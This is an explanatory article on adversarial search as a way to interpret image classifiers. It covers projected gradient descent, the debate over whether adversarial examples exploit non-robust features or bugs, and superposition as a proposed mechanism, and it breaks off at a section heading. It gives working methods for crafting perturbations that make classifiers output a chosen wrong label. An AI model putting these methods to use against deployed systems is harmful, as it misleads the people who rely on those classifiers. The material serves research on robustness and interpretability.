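# Adversarial search as a way of understanding AI models

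## How searching for inputs can explain a model

Adversarial search is a way of studying a machine learning model by looking for inputs that make it behave in a chosen way. A researcher picks the behaviour, such as a particular wrong label on a photograph or a strong response from one unit inside the network, and then optimises or samples inputs until the model produces it. The technique is best known as a method of attack, but it also belongs to interpretability, the study of what models have learned and why they produce their outputs, because the inputs it finds can reveal behaviour that ordinary test data never triggers.

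### Models, gradients and the search itself

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by adding one token to the text and running again. Both are usually neural networks, which pass the input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights that were set during training and stay the same for every input. The layer's outputs, called activations, change with the input. A single unit in a layer is called a neuron.

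A loss measures how far the model's output is from a given label. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each input number, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. A computer can calculate all the entries with one forward and one backward pass through the layers, even for a large image. Training uses gradients to change the weights, while a search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

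Take an image x and a label t that is wrong for it. A targeted search looks for the changed image x′ that makes the loss towards t as small as possible while staying within a distance ε of the original:

minimise L(x′, t) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses this form. The double bars denote a distance, often the largest change to any single pixel value. With that measure and ε = 8/255, each value can move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Without this limit, the search could replace the photograph with a picture of t.

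The standard way to solve the problem for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It runs as follows.

1. Start from x, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of L(x′, t) at the current point.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project: wherever a value has gone further than ε from its original, put it back at the limit.
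5. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then check whether the model now outputs t.

In symbols, one round is x′ ← Π(x′ − α·sign(∇L(x′, t))), where ∇L is the gradient and Π the projection. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes the update with a plus sign because its search raises the loss on the correct label instead of lowering the loss on a chosen wrong one.

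*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an older method that takes a single step of the full size ε. This would be exact if the model were linear, but the gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves, so PGD's many small steps usually do better. PGD can still end at a point where the loss is lower than it could be. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from sets of handwritten digits and very small photographs. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

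PGD needs access to the model's weights to compute the gradient, and it needs inputs that can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so searches over text either use the gradient as a hint about which token to swap in or sample candidates without it.

### From attack to instrument

An input that makes a model fail shows only how the model responds to that one input. To learn about the model more generally, the researcher describes the pattern in the input that the search found, uses that description to predict how the model will respond to new inputs, and then runs those inputs to test the prediction.

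In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched for a patch that would make an image classifier label bees as flies. The resulting patch showed coloured circles. If the circles caused the error, a natural object with coloured circles should cause it too, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". One pasted photograph is more an illustration than a test, but the prediction could have failed, and then the description of the patch would have been wrong too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims in general should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

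The description step fails most often. A PGD perturbation looks like faint noise to a person, and the description "this noise turns bees into flies" doesn't help predict how the model will respond to any other picture. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) lists adversarial examples among interpretation methods and names this as their drawback. To address it, Casper and colleagues searched over the internal settings of an image generator and added terms to the loss that discouraged fine-grained patterns, so that the result was more likely to be something a person could name.

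Researchers have tried to learn about models from their failures since the first work on adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found barely visible perturbations by maximising a network's prediction error, and presented them as evidence about the function that networks learn. They also reported that the same perturbation could make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the same input. Goodfellow and colleagues then used the attacks to argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, used adversarial search to test interpretations. They made 500,000 adversarial images and looked at which ones activated neurons that earlier methods would have labelled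 as object detectors. One neuron responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to assorted objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to images that actually contained birds. The label "bird head detector" therefore fit the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs but not its behaviour in general. A survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, later treated many existing attacks as extensions of interpretation methods.

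### Attribution, probing and search on one small model

Two other families of methods, attribution and probing, address similar questions. Attribution, also called saliency, scores how much each part of a given input contributed to the output. One simple version multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

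A model with three inputs is enough to show how the methods differ. Let f = 2·x1 + 0·x2 + 3·x3, and let the input be (1, 1, 0), so the output is 2. For simplicity, the probe receives the three input values as its activations.

| Input | Value | Weight | Gradient times input | Can a probe read it? | Change in f if raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes | +2 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
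| x3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Yes | +3 |

Gradient times input gives all the credit to x1, which correctly explains where this output of 2 came from. A probe reads x2 perfectly although the model ignores it, and it would read x1 and x3 just as well, so a researcher cannot tell from the probe's success which of the three matters. A search that may raise any one of them by 1 picks x3, which is absent from this input and received an attribution score of zero.

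What the search finds depends on which changes to the input it can make. If all three inputs may move by up to 1 at once, as in the usual setting for images, raising both x1 and x3 works best and brings f to 7. Attribution similarly depends on a baseline. Gradient times input uses a baseline of all zeros. With a baseline of (0, 0, 1), the same calculation gives x3 a score of −3, because its absence now lowers the output. But someone would have to suspect already that x3 matters to choose that baseline.

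The raw gradient, (2, 0, 3), does point to x3. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a linear model of two investments, one returning 1.05 per dollar and the other 10. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000, yet the next dollar should go into the second. Multiplying the gradient by the input shows how much each feature contributed, while adversarial perturbations use the raw gradient, which shows what to change. Liu and colleagues state that the gradient that marks the important features around the current input is also the most effective local direction for an attack.

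So on a linear model the search adds nothing to the raw gradient, but it can do better on a nonlinear one. Suppose 6·max(0, x3 − 0.5) replaces 3·x3 in the model. The new term still contributes 3 when x3 is 1, but its gradient at x3 = 0 is zero, so the raw gradient and gradient times input both miss the effect of x3. A PGD run that starts from the input would miss it too. A search that tries each change in turn would find it, and so would a PGD run that happens to start with x3 above 0.5, which is the practical reason for random restarts.

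Real networks can also contain information that is readable but unused, much like x2. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, since it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on an equal amount of data in which tense did vary, and 50% for guessing. Much of the information seems to have come from pretrained word representations, because accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the models started from random ones.

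To check whether the model uses the direction that the probe found, a researcher can remove that direction from the activations and see whether the output changes. In the small model, erasing x2 leaves f at 2, which correctly shows that this output does not depend on x2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unchanged output is weaker evidence in a large network, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

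### What a successful search establishes

The search on the small model found x3, which supports the claim that raising x3 can cause a higher output. This result doesn't establish that the model relies on x3 when it handles ordinary data, or that outputs driven by x3 are common.

Suppose x3 is 0 in every input the model receives in use. Deleting the weight of 3 would then change no output on ordinary data, so the model does not rely on x3 there in any useful sense. Now suppose x3 is 1 in one ordinary input out of 10,000. The model does rely on x3 for that input, since setting it to 0 would lower the output by 3, but this behaviour is rare. The search returns x3 in both cases because its result depends on the function f, the starting input and the distance limit, and not on how often each input occurs in use.

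In real image classifiers, a pattern can cause an output even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on one model, then tested the resulting images on copies trained the same way from different random starting weights. A perturbation that also shifts the copies' outputs has probably altered a pattern in the data that all the models learned. One that barely affects the copies has exploited a quirk of the first model's weights, which they call an adversarial bug. At small values of ε, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs, while at larger values most altered patterns in the data.

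In a further experiment, Crawford and colleagues compared ordinary PGD images with images built not to transfer to other models. The attacked model gave the target label to 100% of the ordinary images and 98% of the others. The researchers then applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the model had seen in training. About 95% of the ordinary images kept the wrong label, while about 86% of the others went back to the correct one. The search's success rate did not show this difference. Crawford and colleagues expect some images to fall between the two kinds. Their measure also assumes that separately trained copies of a model learn much the same patterns, which will not hold for every architecture.

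Ilyas and colleagues argue that many perturbations alter non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. To show this, they had to train new models on the perturbed images, and they grant that some adversarial examples exploit no such features. Claims that a model relies on a pattern need this kind of additional evidence. The most direct test is to remove the pattern from ordinary inputs that contain it and check that the output changes more than it does after a comparable edit elsewhere. Claims about frequency need a count over a sample of ordinary use.

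A failed search establishes less than a successful one. It may have started in the wrong place, stopped too early or worked under too tight a limit, as the bent version of the small model shows. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but not that it is absent.

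## Image perturbations and non-robust features

Casper and colleagues described their patch and tested the description on new images. People can't do this with a PGD perturbation because it looks like noise. Ilyas and colleagues tested perturbations without describing them, by training a new model on perturbed images and measuring how well it classified ordinary photographs. If the new model does well, the perturbations probably contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs, even if people can't see them.

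### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label on average after an attacker has applied the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set:

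E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ well above zero but fails the second even at γ = 0, which means the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose two measurements of an image, A and B, are independent and normally distributed within each class. A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The sign of A gives the right class 84% of the time and the sign of B 98% of the time. If an attacker can move either measurement by up to 0.2, the sign of A is still right at least 79% of the time, but the sign of B can be right as little as 2% of the time, because the attack can reverse the sign of B's average in each class. Usefulness, as measured in the definitions, then falls from 0.71 to 0.57 for A and from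 0.89 to −0.89 for B.

Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies mainly on B, because B is the better predictor. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem and proved that adversarial training (training on attacked inputs with their correct labels) produces a classifier that behaves as if the data were noisier than they are. This matters most for measurements that vary little. Adding 0.1 to both variances, for instance, would change the weights to about 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

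The example is also relevant to attribution. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so a gradient map of the ordinary classifier would show almost only B, even though the classes differ far more in A. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation method that forces its maps of an ordinary model to look sensible to people will hide patterns the model uses.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

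Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Some used Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of a larger photograph collection into nine classes such as dog, bird and fish. The experiments limited each perturbation's L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

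Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" training set, in which they wanted only the features used by an adversarially trained model to help predict the label. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent until its activations in that model's last layer before the output matched those of x. They then gave the changed image x's label. Because they picked the starting image without looking at its label, whatever remained of that image should not help predict x's label.

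A new model trained on this set in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 21.9% under PGD attack at the 0.5 limit. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%. As a control, the researchers built another set the same way from an ordinary model's activations, and a model trained on it scored 87.7% and 0%. Changing only the training data therefore produced some robustness, though much less than adversarial training.

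The other two sets test the perturbations themselves. The procedure for each image was:

1. Choose a target class t. In the random-label set, t is equally likely to be any class. In the shifted-label set, t is always the next class in the list, so cats go to "deer" and deer to "dog".
2. Run 100 steps of PGD against an ordinary model to make it output t.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label t.

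A person looking at the shifted-label set would see every cat mislabelled as "deer". A new model can fit these labels in two ways. It can learn to label things that look like cats as "deer", but then it will get nearly every clean test image wrong. Or it can learn that the faint patterns added by PGD indicate "deer", which helps on the test set only if clean photographs of deer also contain those patterns. If PGD had only exploited a quirk of the first model's weights, the patterns would have no connection with real deer, and the new model would do no better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. In the random-label set, the visible content does not predict the label, so it is less likely to mislead the new model.

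| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, where 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

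The shifted-label result is the more surprising of the two, because the visible content pointed to the wrong answer throughout training. Ilyas and colleagues also tested that model against the shifted labels, on which a model that had learned from the visible content would do well. It scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels. They then rebuilt the set using an adversarially trained model in step 2, whose output such small perturbations rarely change. The new model trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. So the signal came from the perturbations, and it disappeared when the attacked model relied on few non-robust features.

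This experiment also sets a stricter test than the definition it was meant to support. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. All its predictive power comes from the robust part, while the attack works on the useless part. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this point about the definition but noted that such mixtures could not explain the experiment's result. PGD would have changed only the useless part, leaving the robust part tied to the wrong label, so the new model would have failed on clean images.

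### Leaks and distillation

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the work and published their experiments with the replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, and that each then reproduced the main result with his own code. The dispute was about what the result meant.

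One worry was that robust features had leaked into the random-label set. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because the attack is too small to turn a dog's value into a cat's. Assigning labels at random makes the feature uncorrelated with the label, but the attack then moves the feature slightly towards each assigned label. This restores a small correlation that a new model can learn from.

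Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak. He took ten features from a linear classifier whose robustness he could prove, trained a linear model on those features alone, and tested it on clean CIFAR-10 images. The model reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-label set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak explains about a quarter of the accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. Nonlinear features might explain more. The same method gave 6.8% on the shifted-label set, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leak there. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had designed the shifted-label set partly to rule out such a leak.

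Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a broader objection. He trained a model briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and had it label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with its wrong labels, and didn't perturb them. A new model trained only on these errors still classified 49.7% of test images correctly. In another experiment, a model trained on handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits. A new model trained on those nonsensical labels then classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the original experiment was a case of distillation, in which a model acquires what another has learned by training on its labels, and that this didn't require the perturbations.

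Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass from one model to the next, and said that this was their own hypothesis. For example, a half-trained model might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs. A new model can learn the same association from the wrong label, and it helps on the test set because frogs do tend to appear against green. If the first model's features had not been useful, passing them on would not have produced a useful model. But this reply also depends on evidence, which Nakkiran supplied, that labels from a trained model are not enough by themselves to produce a useful new one.

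### Perturbations that exploit one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, added a second term to the usual PGD loss, so that the search minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here f is the attacked model, t is the target label and y is the correct label. The fᵢ are ten other models of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The added term penalises any change that lowers the probability these ten models assign to the correct label, which discourages patterns that they share with f. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained model that was not used in the search, and repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The results below are for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value.

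| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked model outputs the target | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A freshly trained model outputs the target | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Model retrained on the images, scored on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same model, scored on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The attacked model assigned the target label to nearly all the images from both searches, but a new model learned about the real classes only from the PGD images. This answers Wallace's objection fairly well, because if labels from a trained model were enough, the new model should have learned from both sets.

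The shifted-label result doesn't prove that Nakkiran's perturbations carry no signal, because a new model can fit shifted labels from the visible content alone and might have ignored a signal that was there. Crawford and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the experiment with random labels, which the visible content doesn't help predict. Their model scored 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% for a model trained on a random-label set made with ordinary PGD.

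The PGD column of the table complicates one of the original claims. In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and his co-authors argued that models trained on the shifted-label set learn the non-robust features better than the robust ones. That was true of their own set (43.7% on true labels against 16.2% on shifted ones), but in Nakkiran's replication the retrained model did better on the shifted labels. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the model again did better on true labels (33.2% against 27.3%). All these versions support the claim that PGD perturbations contain a signal, but which kind of feature a new model learns better depends on the setup.

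Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. An attacker could then flip its answer on almost all test images by changing each pixel by 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. Its fragility came from memorising wrong labels rather than from any pattern in the images.

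Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so removing every bug from a model would still leave it vulnerable to attack. The two sides ended up agreeing on this, and the remaining question was how often adversarial examples exploit useful features and how often they exploit bugs.

### How the mix changes with attack strength

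Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. For each successful adversarial example, they compared the average output of four retrained copies on the original image with their average output on the perturbed one. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Dividing by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes gives the score:

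score = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / average JS between clean images of classes y and t

where F is the averaged output of the copies. Suppose the copies' outputs on clean cats and clean deer typically differ by 0.8. A perturbation that moves their output on a cat by 0.04 then scores 0.05, and has probably exploited a bug. One that moves it by 0.8 scores 1, meaning that the copies' output changes as much as it would if someone had swapped the cat for a deer.

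The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.10 at each limit ε on the change to any pixel value.

| Training of the attacked model | ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
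| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

A stricter cut-off than 0.10 gives lower figures, with only 23.1% of the examples at ε = 1/255 scoring below 0.01, but the trend is the same. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller changes than data features do, and that a gradient search tends to find data features once the limit is large enough to allow them. Nakkiran's results fit this reading. At 8/255 his search found a bug for nearly every image, while PGD at the same limit hardly ever found one. The mix in the table therefore depends partly on PGD, and a small share of bugs among PGD examples doesn't mean that a model has few bugs.

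The test with random crops and rotations, described earlier, supports the split. In that test, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples kept their target label, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones reverted to the correct label. Training with random crops and rotations favors patterns that survive them, so an example that a slight rotation can undo is unlikely to depend on such a pattern.

A training method that affects only one of these weaknesses provides better evidence that they are separate. The method, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains a model towards weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At ε = 1/255, it cut the share of examples scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest L2 perturbation that altered data features averaged 0.38, the same as for ordinary training, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained model.

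Crawford and colleagues also used the score to investigate why the "robust" training set gives so much less protection than adversarial training. In their replication, a model trained on that set kept 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained model kept 61.6%. If bugs were the cause, most of the successful examples at 8/255 would have had low scores, but only 9.6% were below 0.10. The model had apparently learned non-robust features again, from images that were supposed to lack them. They suggest that a robust feature can be made up of many fragile ones, which a new model can learn and use separately. If so, filtering a dataset is not enough to remove non-robust features, because which features exist also depends on how a model processes the images.

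### Patterns that only some kinds of training pick up

The retrained models described so far all learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help models that learn in other ways. They argued that predicting labels is weak evidence that a feature is real, since even a meaningless mark added to the images of one class will predict the label. In their view, a real feature should be useful under several kinds of training.

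Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching activations, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained four kinds of model on each. One learned from labels. The others used contrastive learning (giving similar activations to two altered copies of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden parts of an image) and diffusion (removing added noise). These three don't use labels, so they were tested by training a linear probe on their activations to classify the images. For each kind of training, Li and colleagues divided the accuracy by what the same training achieved on the original images, then took the lowest of the four ratios. It was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. For the original label-trained results, they list nearly equal figures of 0.854 and 0.823.

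Models trained in different ways seem to rely on different non-robust features. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive model, a new contrastive model trained on them reached 60.0% accuracy, but a model trained on them with labels reached only 18.7%. Similarly, adversarial examples made against a label-trained network transferred well to label-trained networks of quite different designs, but poorly to a contrastive network of the same design.

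The separation isn't complete, though. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. When the researchers replaced the contrastive loss with a plain distance between the activations of the original and perturbed images, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

The paper's title overstates these results. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and their features remain useful by that definition. Li and colleagues use a stricter standard, and non-robust features fail it, possibly because a model that fills in missing parts of a picture can ignore a pattern too faint to see with very little increase in its error. The model may therefore never learn the pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label well. The study does show that the patterns PGD finds depend on the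 training objective as well as on the photographs.

### What transfer establishes

If a perturbation also changes the output of freshly trained copies, the search has probably found something that models learn from this data and this kind of training, not only a quirk of one set of weights. The link between transfer and useful patterns has held up in several tests. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted-label set made with a separate, ordinary ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the designs that reached higher accuracy on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's examples to the plot. Those examples barely transferred and models learned almost nothing from them, so they fell on the same trend line.

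Transfer is still indirect evidence that a pattern predicts the true label, because copies can share mistakes. If copies of Nakkiran's network for black and white squares were trained on the same 10,000 images, they would all have to fit the same wrong labels and might develop weak spots in the same places. The copies that Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 also shared their training images. Training the copies on separate images, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, reduces this risk. Retraining on the perturbed images with random or shifted labels is a more direct test, but it requires building a whole dataset.

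A transfer rate also depends on which models the researcher tries. The same perturbation can transfer to every network trained on labels in a test but to hardly any trained contrastively, so a researcher who claims that it reflects "the data" should specify which training methods the claim covers. Transfer also doesn't make a pattern easier to understand. Half of the PGD images in Nakkiran's test fooled a new network, but to a person they still looked like photographs with faint noise.

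A perturbation that doesn't transfer to other networks can still show something true about the network it was found on. Nakkiran's search made the attacked model give the chosen label on 98.6% of images. Anyone relying on that model would need to know this, even though a retrained copy would almost never make the same mistake.

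## Superposition as an explanation of adversarial perturbations

Retraining and transfer tests can show whether a perturbation contains patterns that other models also learn, but not how the network turns many faint changes to an image into a wrong answer. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's ear, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. If an attack works through this overlap, the pattern it adds may have little to do with the class the model reports.

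### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a model small enough for them to measure the overlap directly. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

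h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the weight matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Before the offset and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

Wᵢ·h = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + sum over j ≠ i of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ

The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the interference between features i and j, the share of feature j's value that is added to the readout of feature i. It is zero when Wᵢ and Wⱼ are at right angles, but in m dimensions at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other.

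Elhage and colleagues trained the model with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and didn't store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

Suppose five features, A to E, are represented by unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart in order around a circle. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If A is absent and B is active at strength 1, A's readout is 0.31, which an offset of −0.31 would cancel. If both of A's neighbours, B and E, are active at strength 1, A's readout rises to 0.62. B and E also lower each other's readouts by 0.81, to 0.19, so the absent feature A has the strongest readout of the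 five.

If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, A's two neighbours appear together in only one input in 400. The error therefore adds little to the average training loss, but a search can produce that combination every time.

Small perturbations exploit the same overlap. Ignoring the ReLU, a perturbation of L2 length ε that changes only A raises A's readout by ε. A perturbation of the same length that changes all five features, A to E, in the proportions 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 raises it by 1.58ε. Elhage and colleagues calculated such attacks using perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that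 don't involve it.

### Interventions on toy models and on ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. One of their four lines of evidence is theoretical. Superposition would explain, for example, why perturbations look like noise (they change many unrelated features at once) and why robust models lose accuracy (they can store fewer features). This evidence is fairly weak because these facts were known before the explanation was proposed.

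Two more lines of evidence come from toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 models on data of different sparsity. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. Under a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall with features per dimension, but it dropped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis expect the bias to work against their result, since an input with fewer active features should be harder to attack.

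They then intervened in the other direction, training models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one. The robust models also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

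The last evidence comes from ResNet18, an image classifier whose true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition directly, so they compared versions with different strengths of adversarial training and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each. An SAE splits activations into many features, with few active at once. With the number of active features fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the more robust models' activations were easier to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which would make reconstruction easier even if the features overlapped as much as before.

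In the ordinary network's last stage, clean images activated 126 SAE features on average and PGD images activated 351, about 2.8 times as many. Images from a single-step attack activated only 128. Attacks that switch on many interfering features would produce the increase under PGD, but an SAE might also need more features to describe any unusual activation.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition, and found that it often doesn't. The paper counts features using an effective number, e^H, where H is the entropy of the SAE features' shares of total activity. Four features with equal shares count as 4, while one feature with 97% of the activity and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. On small images of digits and clothing, adversarial training raised this number by up to 100% with two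 classes and cut it by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many.

This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis but doesn't rule out interference as a mechanism. The count measures how evenly activity is spread over features, not the angles between them, and a network with spare dimensions could add features without adding overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review both studies in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally, or whether it is necessary.

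### Predicting which perturbations work and transfer

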